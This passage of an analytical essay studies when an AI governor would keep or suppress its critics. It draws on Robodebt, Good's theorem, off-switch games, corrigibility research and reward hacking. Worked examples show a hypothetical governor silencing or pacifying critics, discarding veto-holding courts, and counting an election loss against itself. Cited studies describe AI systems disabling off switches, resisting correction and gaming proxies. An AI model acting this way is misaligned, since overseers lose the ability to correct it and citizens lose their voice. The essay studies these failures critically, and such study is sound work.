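
Such a record might have made it harder to remove averaging from the cabinet proposal without an explanation. The record alone would not have been enough, because the 2014 legal advice was in the files all along and the officials who held it chose not to share it. Someone outside the department must also be able to demand the record while the policy is still running.

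A record of dissent can also endanger the dissenters. Niu retells the story of Zhao Gao, a chancellor who brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. A department could use a log of objections to find and punish objectors in the same way, so it should not control who can read the log.

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracy depends on officials who argue with their superiors, delay decisions and sometimes disobey. He accepts that algorithms may suit some tasks. Albania plans to have an AI system choose government suppliers, and he thinks this may be one such task because human officials there have often been corrupt. But he argues that some state functions must stay in human hands even if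 an algorithm would perform them more efficiently. Having employees click "approve" would not be enough for him, because they need an institution in which they can really resist.

Robodebt supports part of Livermore's argument. It removed the staff who checked debts before the department demanded payment, and some of them would probably have refused to bill the fruit picker. Tudge's manual step did not restore that safeguard, since the department went on using averaging for most debts. But human officials also removed the warnings from the proposal, misled the Ombudsman and left the lawyers' advice in draft. They protected the scheme by using the power to delay that Livermore values. The freedom to refuse helps only if officials have a reason to use it against a bad policy, and those in Human Services had career reasons not to.

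Livermore also writes that an algorithm will always carry out its orders, but language models now refuse some instructions. The people who train a model influence what it refuses, though, and a government that controlled the training could try to produce one that would send the letters.

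## Why an uncertain AI governor would keep its critics

The officials who ran Robodebt had a savings target and little to gain from learning that their method was wrong. An AI governor that wanted to make good decisions would have a reason to listen to its critics. If it never expected to leave office, it would keep them voluntarily only if they improved its decisions enough to outweigh the trouble they caused. Decision theory offers a way to calculate that improvement.

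### Good's theorem

In a 1967 note, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before acting. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds a similar argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and notes that Frank Ramsey had proved much the same result in a note he never published.

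The theorem compares two expected utilities, meaning averages of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. Let *e* stand for something the governor might learn, P(*e*) for its probability, and EU(*d* | *e*) for the expected utility of decision *d* once the governor has learned *e*. Then:

Σₑ P(*e*) × max EU(*d* | *e*) ≥ max EU(*d*)

Each maximum picks out the best available decision. The left side is how well the governor expects to do if it learns before deciding, and the right side is how well it expects to do if it decides now. A governor that decides now must choose one decision to cover every possibility. If it learns first, it can choose the best decision for each thing it might learn, and it could still make its original choice every time. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes, where a government that picks the best regime for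 each American state will do at least as well as one that picks a single regime for the whole country.

The two sides are equal if nothing the governor could learn would change its decision. Otherwise the left side is larger, and the difference is the value of the information. The theorem guarantees a better result only on average, because a true report can still mislead.

The proof needs three conditions. The evidence must be free, which for Ahmed and Salow means that getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunities. The governor must update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then act on them. And receiving the evidence must change nothing except the governor's beliefs. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who would rather not learn who the villain is first, because knowing would spoil the novel.

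Critics often break the last condition. A city that consults people about a rent cap gives landlords time to raise rents before the cap begins. An autocrat who lets people complain together learns from them, but also helps them organize against him. A governor may then do better by not asking, even if the answers would be accurate and cost nothing to collect.

Evidence can also do harm when it is blurred. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions and a single hand, which an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so she should bet that the number is even, and she will lose. At every position, a glance leads her to the losing bet. The example depends on her not knowing exactly what the glance told her, since otherwise she could work out the true position. A governor asking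 whether a rule helps or harms people will seldom face a case like this. It is more likely to have trouble putting a single number on its uncertainty, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs.

### What critics of a housing rule are worth

Suppose a city's AI governor is considering a limit on the deposits that landlords may demand. If the rule helps, people without savings will find homes more easily, which the governor scores as +10. If it backfires, landlords will turn those people away, which it scores as −12. Doing nothing scores 0. The governor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rule would help, so adopting it without asking anyone has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.

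The city also has critics, who object to 80 per cent of harmful rules and 30 per cent of helpful ones. The governor could choose to adopt the rule only if the critics do not object.

| Effect of the rule | Critics | Probability | Governor's score | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Silent | 0.42 | +10 | 4.20 |
| Helps | Object | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Harms | Silent | 0.08 | −12 | −0.96 |
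| Harms | Object | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

Heeding the critics is worth 3.24 to the governor, which is 2.04 more than it would get without the dissent channel. The critics are wrong fairly often, and have an 18 per cent chance of talking the governor out of a good rule. They are still worth having because they have a 32 per cent chance of stopping a bad one.

Their value depends on how confident the governor already is.

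| Confidence that the rule helps | Expected score without critics | Expected score with critics | Value of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 60% | 1.20 | 3.24 | 2.04 |
| 70% | 3.40 | 4.18 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 5.60 | 5.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 7.80 | 7.80 | 0 |

With these scores, the governor should adopt the rule if it is more than about 55 per cent sure that the rule helps. An objection lowers its confidence from 60 to 36 per cent, so it drops the rule. But if it starts at 80 per cent, an objection lowers its confidence only to 60 per cent, and it still adopts the rule. If it starts above about 76 per cent, it would act despite any objection, so the channel has no value and even a small expense, such as a clerk's salary, is a reason to close it.

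A governor that is 80 per cent sure that a rule will help still expects one such rule in five to do harm. It ignores the critics because they are not accurate enough to change its mind, so it might do better to look for more accurate critics than to have none. To change its mind at 90 per cent confidence, critics would have to be at least 7.5 times as likely to object to a harmful rule as to a helpful one, and the critics in the example are less than three times as likely.

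The governor could also err by valuing its critics one at a time. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure of the rule and can consult two groups, each as accurate as the critics above, whose errors are independent. Either group alone is worth nothing, because one objection would not be enough to make the governor drop the rule. If both object, its confidence falls to 36 per cent and it should drop the rule. Together the groups are therefore worth about 0.8, but a governor that reviewed their budgets separately would close both.

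### The off-switch game

The housing governor is unsure only how to achieve its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an AI system that is unsure what people want. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth *U* to the human, which may be positive or negative, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Only the human knows *U*, but the robot's goal is to make the result as good for her as possible.

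If the human is rational, she will stop the robot only when the action would be bad for her. The robot therefore has nothing to fear from waiting. If she lets it continue, the action was good, and if she switches it off, she has prevented a bad one. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is:

Δ = min { E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

The first quantity is what the robot expects to gain from good actions, and the second is what it expects to lose from bad ones. In the housing example they are 6 and 4.8, so an infallible critic would be worth 4.8 to the governor. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99 per cent sure the action is good.

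The robot must treat the human's choice as evidence about *U*. If it thought she pressed the switch at random, it would learn nothing about *U* from her choice and would usually prefer to decide for itself. It must also be trying to serve her. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving an AI system this goal is a difficult open problem.

The decision-maker in Good's theorem can ignore what it learns, but a robot that waits in the game must accept the human's answer. Suppose the housing governor is 90 per cent sure that its rule helps. It expects to score 7.80 whether it has no critics or critics who can only advise it, but only 6.06 if the same critics can veto the rule. It could therefore tolerate a free complaints desk but have a reason to get rid of a court or parliament that could block it.

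### Critics who make mistakes or lack information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer her an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and she is unlikely to recognize a real fault. To study such cases, they model a human who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its reason to wait becomes:

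Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(*C*)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the robot act, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better for her. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices track her interests. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. If the robot is certain about *U*, the first term disappears, and the robot will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake.

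Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that excessive uncertainty makes it less useful, and more so the more actions it has to choose from. A governor choosing among thousands of possible policies would therefore become much less useful if it were made artificially unsure. There is also a case for sometimes overruling people. Smitha Milli and colleagues, whose work *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews, showed that an AI system that infers what an imperfect human wants can serve her better than one that simply obeys.

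*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the robot learns what the human wants. She sends it a message listing some of her preferences, such as how much butter she likes in risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from the list, then acts, does nothing or defers to her. If she makes mistakes, it will defer only if it is uncertain about her tastes, and uncertainty alone may not be enough. If communicating also carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even if she is perfectly rational.

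In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. It sometimes deferred when it used any of three methods that tracked uncertainty, but never when it kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network might. In that case it had the same patchy evidence, but its calculations did not include the chance that it was wrong. An AI governor could likewise be badly mistaken about what people want and still see no use for critics.

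In the original game the human also knows exactly how good the action is. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), both sides know only part of the situation. The robot may have a reason to disable its off switch even if the human reasons perfectly, because the robot has facts the human lacks. If the robot is fully informed, it never needs to defer. A governor with every household's records would usually know more than any one critic but would not be fully informed. It might not know, for instance, that a foreman was firing tenants who asked for a morning off to re-register.

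*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes harm that both sides want to avoid. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator cannot see this. The grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the shelf is unsound, so by her estimate the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or +49, and she would say yes if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall.

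If the operator knew that the robot asked only when it had found a danger, she would stop it at once. Over repeated rounds, she can learn what its questions mean, either by seeing stacks fall or because the robot keeps asking until she understands. Learning from accidents would be a poor method for a city, since tenants would suffer them. A governor that consulted people about everything would teach them to ignore its questions, including the ones about risky rules.

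### A mistaken objective

An AI system can be uncertain about many things and still be wrong about something it never doubts. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests what happens when, 10 per cent of the time, a programmer's sign error makes the system count a harm as a benefit. The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to people and a risky one worth 2 in good conditions and −50 in bad ones. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. With the error, the system scores the risky action at +54 in bad conditions, so it takes that action whatever it learns about the conditions.

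Adding an off switch makes no difference, because the faulty system does not stop when ordered to. The fault coincides with bad conditions 5 per cent of the time, and people lose an average of 2.5 as a result. They can never gain more than 2 from the system, so on average they lose by using it, whatever instructions they give.

A housing governor could have the same fault if its objective counted each eviction as a home made available. If tenants complained that evictions were rising, the governor would believe them and conclude that its policy was working. More complaints would not correct the fault, because the governor already had the facts right.

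Carey considers a system that obeys shutdown orders because its programmers hard-coded it to, and otherwise does what it thinks best. People can then gain 0.9 on average, but the benefit disappears if the system finds a way to keep them from being able to give the order. A large reward for shutting down makes the system shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward only matches what it expects from continuing, it will avoid shutdown for a trivial advantage. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately, in a system that has no reason to remove it.

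*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also builds in deference, as a separate part of what the system values. It proves that, for a single decision, such a system will wait and preserve its off switch in cases where a system that simply seeks reward would not. It also shows that a system can accept correction without benefiting people, and vice versa.

A law could similarly require an AI governor to suspend a rule when a court ordered it to, even if the governor was sure the court was wrong. This protection would fail if the governor could keep cases out of court, as Australia's welfare department did for years by settling them. Critics would also then rely on the law for protection, rather than on the governor's wish to be accurate, which was supposed to make it keep them voluntarily.

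### When the governor expects to learn nothing more

Even a well-designed governor might one day finish learning from its critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this undermines the case for uncertainty, an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. The robot in the off-switch game waits because the human has information it lacks. But it might do better by keeping control, learning everything she can tell it, and then acting without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a robot with other sources of information may disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide.

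*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to switch it off, pointing out that it does not know the colour. It asks them, and once they tell it the colour is red, it no longer needs them.

The article also reports Yudkowsky's exchange with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell replied that the paperclip system had ruled out people's real preferences from the start, which no sensible designer would allow. He said a system that began with a wide range of possibilities would act cautiously, ask permission and gradually improve its estimate of what people want. Even if its final estimate was slightly wrong, it might still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

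Yudkowsky answered that the system will stop listening once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth collecting, which can happen before it is certain. It can also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He also believes that any learning rule people now know how to write would settle on something far from what they value.

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the system could end up with a wrong picture of human values that nobody could correct. Russell's optimism is reasonable if this cannot happen, but if it can, the system's earlier uncertainty will not protect the people who discover the mistake. Yudkowsky is clearly right that a system can stop listening while it is still far from certain. In the housing example, the governor already has no use for its critics at 80 per cent confidence.

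### A society that keeps changing

People move, prices rise and children grow up with different opinions from their parents, so a governor could never finish learning about the people it governs. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that its deposit rule helps, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a helpful rule will turn harmful and stay that way. If it hears nothing in the meantime, its confidence will fall below 76 per cent in the fifth year, and the critics will become useful again. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, the same drop will take 22 years.

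This is a good reason to ask people again periodically, but a weaker reason to keep a permanent opposition. A governor could close the channel for four years, save the money and reopen it in the fifth. By then the tenants' association might have dissolved and the people who understood deposits might have found other work. A governor that anticipated this would pay to keep its critics in practice, much as cities pay firefighters between fires. It might not do so if it could learn of changes from household records instead.

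The governor would also have to expect people's preferences to change. If it assumed they were fixed, it would treat new complaints as noise. Mathematical work on changing preferences is at an early stage. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that repeatedly helps a human whose preferences may change in every round. Its main model fixes the sequence of changes before the first round. The paper also proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn in the adaptive case, where the sequence is not fixed in advance. A governor's policies would change the society it was learning about. A deposit rule, for example, affects who moves to the city and what they come to expect. If the governor could influence people's preferences, it could also reduce its uncertainty by making people easier to predict.

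### Errors about means and disagreements about ends

Evidence can change the probabilities in the housing calculation, but not the scores of +10 and −12, which come from the governor's objective. The governor can therefore use a landlord's warning that owners will turn poor tenants away, because it points to a possible error in how the governor pursues that objective. But if someone objects that the city has no right to interfere in private contracts, a governor with a fixed objective won't treat the objection as pointing to an error.

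Her objections can even make the other critics less useful. Suppose that people who share her view object to half of all housing rules, whether the rules help or harm, and that the governor can't tell their objections from other people's. It then hears objections to 65 per cent of helpful rules and 90 per cent of harmful ones, and the value of the channel falls from 2.04 to 0.42. The governor could restore the full value by barring anyone who disagreed with its aim. If it could tell whose objections were whose, it would not need to bar these people, but it would still ignore their objections.

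The robot in the off-switch game does better here, because its goal is to give the human what she wants, and her objection is evidence of what that is. But the game has only one human. A city has tenants who want lower deposits and neighbours who want fewer rules, and a governor that knows exactly what each of them wants must still decide how much weight to give each. If its builders have fixed the weights, a person who thinks the weights are unfair is in the same position as the critic of the housing rule, because the governor will record her opinion as one more preference and weigh it by the method she objects to.

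Benavoli and colleagues suggest a partial solution. They consider a human with several competing goals that she hasn't combined into a single score. The robot may then be unable to rank its options, and because several goals are harder to learn than one, they expect it to defer more often. A governor that left open how to balance tenants' interests against neighbours' would have a reason to ask the city to decide. This would require a procedure, such as a vote, whose result bound the governor.

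Voters settle such questions when they replace one party with another that has different aims. A governor with a fixed objective would count that change as a loss, even if the voters understood its policies perfectly. Suppose its plans score 7 on its objective and a successor's would score 3. The governor would then expect to lose 4 points by allowing an election the successor was sure to win, and no evidence about the voters' reasons would reduce that loss.

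## Why a governor that can change its critics may pacify them

Good's theorem assumes that looking at evidence changes only the decision-maker's beliefs. A governor can also change the evidence, by making complaints harder to file or by influencing what people think of its policies. If its score depends on what people say, changing what they say may raise the score more than fixing the problem they complain about.

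### Observing complaints and controlling them

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to observe and what it has reason to change. A diagram shows the agent's decisions, its score and other relevant factors, with arrows running from causes to effects. An arrow into a decision comes from something the agent knows when it decides.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends how much a person should eat to become fit. The right amount depends on how much she exercises, which the system can't observe directly, so it relies on her step counter. Knowing whether her gym clothes were dirty would also help, since exercise makes them dirty. But the system would have no reason to dirty them itself, because that wouldn't make her fitter.

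If the governor's score depends only on how tenants fare, complaints are a symptom worth observing, but making them disappear would achieve nothing. If the number of complaints is part of the score, the governor also has a control incentive over them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that a causal diagram allows a control incentive over a variable only if arrows lead from the agent's decision to that variable and from there to the score.

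A governor that isn't penalized for complaints may still have a reason to influence them. Suppose it designs the complaint form, reads the complaints, and then decides whether to adopt a rule. The form affects the complaints, which affect the governor's score only through that decision. The governor therefore gains from influencing complaints only if they become more informative, just as the fitness system would gain from a more accurate step counter. It might shorten the form or let people complain anonymously. With a penalty for each complaint, complaints also affect the score directly, so the governor can gain from fewer complaints even if it learns less.

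The diagrams show which incentives are possible, but not how strong they are. A governor penalized for complaints has reason both to hear them and to prevent them, and comparing the strength of those reasons requires numbers.

### When silencing critics pays

In the earlier housing example, the governor was 60 per cent sure that a limit on deposits would help. Heeding its critics raised its expected score from 1.2 to 3.24. Now suppose that each recorded objection takes λ off its score, and that silencing the critics costs it *k*. The critics object half the time (18 per cent of the time to a helpful rule and 32 per cent to a harmful one), so the governor's expected scores are:

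Keep the channel: 3.24 − 0.5λ

Silence the critics: 1.2 − *k*

Silencing wins when λ is greater than 4.08 + 2*k*. If *k* is 0.5, for example, the threshold is 5.08.

| Penalty per objection (λ) | Score if it keeps the channel | Score if it silences critics (*k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

The penalty for an objection doesn't have to be enormous. At the threshold, it is less than half the size of the −12 the governor assigns to the harmful rule the objection warns about.

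The governor may silence its critics even when it knows what it will lose. Without them, its chance of adopting a harmful rule rises from 8 to 40 per cent. It can calculate that silencing them will make housing worse by 2.04 on average and still do it, because objections also lower its score. Explaining the value of criticism to such a governor would not change its choice.

Greater confidence lowers the threshold. At 80 per cent confidence the critics are of no use to the governor, and they object 40 per cent of the time, so the governor gains by silencing them once the penalty λ exceeds 2.5*k*. If *k* is 0.5, the threshold is 1.25. Greater ability probably lowers *k* too, since a system that knows what will calm each household can do it with less effort.

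A law could raise *k* by punishing a governor that interfered with complaints. If *k* is above 1.2, silencing the critics scores less than proposing no rule, which scores 0. With a large enough λ, the governor would then leave its critics alone, but it would also stop proposing anything they might object to.

### Riggable learning

The designers could leave the goal open and let people teach it to the governor, but this works badly if the governor can influence what they teach. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Succeeding as a banker earns a reward of 10, and succeeding as a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor", he can choose his goal by choosing which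 parent to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues call such learning *riggable*, meaning that the agent's actions can change which goal it expects to learn. A governor's learning would be riggable if it had to adopt the aim of whichever group it consulted first and knew that landlords would name an easier aim than tenants.

Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so that asking can reveal the goal but not change it. The child's learning is uninfluenceable if his parents are certain to agree. Learning is also uninfluenceable if the agent is told to follow the goal that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, but not if it is told to follow whatever goal is in the envelope an hour from now, because the agent could write that goal itself.

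Learning can also go wrong even when it is fair on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals, so that its goal will be for the other side to win. Each goal still has a 50 per cent chance, so the process isn't riggable, but the program will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

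In simulations, Armstrong and colleagues placed a learning agent on a small grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents it could ask whether to become a banker or a doctor. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking. Without an answer, it gave each career half the weight, so it went for the money and scored 4.9 by that weighting, but −0.1 by the goal its parents would have named, when it could have scored 0.9. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent went out of its way to ask the mother, whose answer it could already predict. A governor with this flaw could skip a consultation it expected to lose, or hold one only to get official approval for what it already meant to do.

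### Which of a person's preferences should count

Uninfluenceable learning needs a fact to learn, but people's preferences change, and AI systems can help change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's successive preferences such a system should satisfy.

They imagine an AI system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first Bob rates being shown them at −100, but once he believes them he rates it at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, it loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in every later one, so over three or more rounds it does best by converting him.

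The system could follow Bob's original preferences instead, and then it would leave him alone. But if he already believed conspiracy theories when the system first encountered him, under the same rule it would keep showing them to him and try to win him back if he lost interest. Original preferences can also be a poor guide to a good life. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that followed his original preference would push him into poetry and keep him there.

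Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a fault in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | The system may lock in old preferences |
| The person as she would have become without the system | The system cannot help her improve on that, and may still gain from influencing her |
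| The person at each moment, with a ban on influencing her | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, with no thought for the future | The system may still use quick tricks such as clickbait |
| A version of the person that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and the system may still gain from influencing her |
| Every version she could become, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Inaction may be the only option |

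Suppose a tenant loses her rent support under the re-registration rule, and the governor persuades her that the loss was her own fault. The governor has succeeded by her present judgement, though it failed by her original one. Popper saw this danger in planners who mould people to suit the plan. We could always go by her original judgement, but then we would also ignore her if she had changed her mind for a good reason, such as learning that she had misread the rule.

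Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's case can seem desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. So a record of what people wanted before and after can't show whether the governor educated or pacified them. Someone has to examine how the governor changed their minds and whether what it told them was true.

### Remedies and what they give up

The simplest remedy is to leave complaints out of the score, which sets λ to zero. But this reduces the pressure to deal with them. Before Beijing began scoring its offices on complaints, they could ignore complaints at little risk. Without the penalty, an AI governor would act on a complaint only if it revealed something that affected the rest of its score.

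Leaving complaints out of the score may also fail to remove the governor's incentive to control them, because they can still affect the score indirectly. If enough tenants complain about the deposit rule, a court may suspend it, and a governor that expects the rule to help will then expect a lower score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a stricter remedy for what they call *delicate* parts of the world, where the right state is hard to specify and manipulation can easily do harm. The agent gets credit only for effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

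In their example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary robot pushes him into the river. Under the stricter rule, the robot calculates its score as if he will stay where he is whatever it does. Pushing him then adds nothing to its score, so it takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, it will use the short path. A governor built this way would judge a soothing message as if tenants would complain just as much after reading it.

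In the example, the method lowers the score from 10 to 1. The agent can also still change people as a side effect, even when it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who grew more interested in whatever a recommendation system showed them. It slowed the drift in the users' tastes but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be harmful.

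Another remedy is to judge the governor by what people would have wanted without its influence. Everitt and colleagues apply this to a news feed that is rewarded for clicks and can get more of them by making its readers emotional. They would instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the readers' original opinions, so it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Armstrong and colleagues would have an agent follow what someone would have written in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on.

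A city's designers would have to estimate what residents would have wanted without the governor. This might be feasible after a month, but after ten years it would be largely guesswork. The remedy could also exclude legitimate changes of mind. A resident might support lower rents until she saw the governor drive families out to achieve them. If she would never have changed her mind without the governor, her new objection to lower rents would not count.

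Designers could also make the learning process uninfluenceable. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that should collect diamonds but has been told to collect rocks. Its user will correct the instructions if the agent passes her. An agent that protects its current goal walks around her and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that treats her correction as evidence of what she really wants goes to see her as soon as possible.

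This agent has no reason to make feedback less accurate, but it may want more of it than people wish to give. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate its user. Its designers must also specify in advance how feedback relates to what people want, because the agent can't learn this from the feedback alone. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a real correction as noise. For example, if a governor's designers assumed that only troublemakers complain more than once, it would ignore the tenants with the most persistent problems.

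Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with Popper's wish for institutions that stay open to improvement. A city could protect its governor's learning from manipulation by fixing the method at the start, but it could not then correct any mistake in the method.

### Limits on permitted influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and try to limit how they do it. They would let a system pursue people's estimated well-being only within five constraints. The system should avoid setting a person's immediate wants against her deeper values, and she should not later regret the result. It must stay within limits on how far and how fast it shifts her preferences. It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and the less sure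 it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The limit on influence caps a running total. At each step, the system adds the difference between a person's expected preferences and what they would be under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. Suppose the system updates the total monthly, the limit is 12 points, and the governor's messages keep a tenant's support for evening opening hours 2 points below the baseline. The total reaches the limit after six months, even if her opinion has not changed since the first month.

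Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a starting point and leave open how to choose the baseline, measure preferences and set the limits. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) includes their argument in a wider criticism of alignment methods that treat values as fixed.

Their constraints would catch some kinds of pacification better than others. The constraint on factual beliefs would forbid telling a tenant that she had misread a rule when she had read it correctly. The constraint on regret is weaker because it relies on her judgement at the end, when a thoroughly pacified tenant would have no regrets. A budget for each person may also be too generous in politics. If 51 per cent of residents oppose a policy, changing the minds of 2 per cent of residents would turn that majority into a minority. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their problems become harder when many people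 influence one another.

### Would the right objective solve the problem?

One could object that a governor with the right objective would never pacify its critics. In the housing example, this is true if the governor cares only about how the rule affects tenants. Then λ is zero, and silencing the critics loses 2.04 in accuracy plus *k* and gains nothing.

However, the right objective might not make λ exactly zero. Being angry is unpleasant, so a governor that cared about tenants' welfare would count their anger as a small harm in itself. Removing the cause would usually be best, since that also helps tenants in other ways. But if removing it took a lot of resources and sending a reassuring message took almost none, the governor could have a reason to send the message.

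Even an AI system that completely shares a person's goals may sometimes limit what she sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* for an assistant and a human who each see only part of the situation. The assistant might hide something to communicate a more important fact, or to learn what she prefers from how she chooses without it. If she makes more mistakes when she has complete information, it might also withhold some to make her decision easier. The assistant has no reason to test her preferences this way if she can simply tell it what they are, which is another argument for a dissent channel. These results concern what the human sees, not what the assistant hears from her, but a well-meaning governor could still hide things its critics would otherwise object to.

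The larger difficulty is that the governor has to work from a proxy for the right objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true goal. The paper proves that this is nearly impossible when an agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures of policies. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or when the proxy or the true goal gives every policy the same value.

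Suppose that opening the office in the evenings removes 300 complaints a month and helps tenants, while a twelve-page form removes 800 and harms them. A governor that always opens in the evenings can improve its proxy score by switching to the form with a probability of 1 per cent, and again by raising that to 2 per cent, though each step makes tenants worse off. If it could only open in the evenings or do nothing, it would choose correctly using the same proxy. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies exist when an agent has a limited set of policies.

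Past success is therefore a poor reason to trust a proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as a case where a proxy tracks the true goal under some ordinary way of behaving, but optimizing the proxy leads to worse results than that behaviour did. Complaints may track hardship well while clerks only record them, but stop tracking it once a governor tries to reduce the number of complaints.

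A governor that searches through more policies can end up choosing a worse one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses cases where extreme errors in the proxy are more common than extreme successes at the true goal. In these cases, as the agent selects for higher proxy scores, it increasingly picks policies that the proxy overrates, and beyond some point the true result declines. A governor that compares ten policies may choose evening opening because it never considers the twelve-page form, but one that compares ten million will probably find the form and easier ways to keep people quiet.

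Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend this concern to very capable systems with a fixed objective based only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, such a system produces catastrophic results unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because finding the extreme outcomes that a flawed objective rates highly takes competence. The proof gives a reason to be more cautious about a fixed proxy when a system is more capable, though it doesn't show that a city's governor would meet the conditions.

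Marklund and colleagues find that limiting a system's capability by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results. A city could similarly limit its governor to a published list of policies and have someone else run the complaints desk. The city would miss some good policies that nobody had thought to list, but the governor could not choose the twelve-page form.

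## Language models trained on approval

The governor with the twelve-page complaint form is hypothetical, but companies already train language models on users' reactions. A chatbot may get better ratings by flattering users than by giving them useful answers.

### How a model learns from ratings

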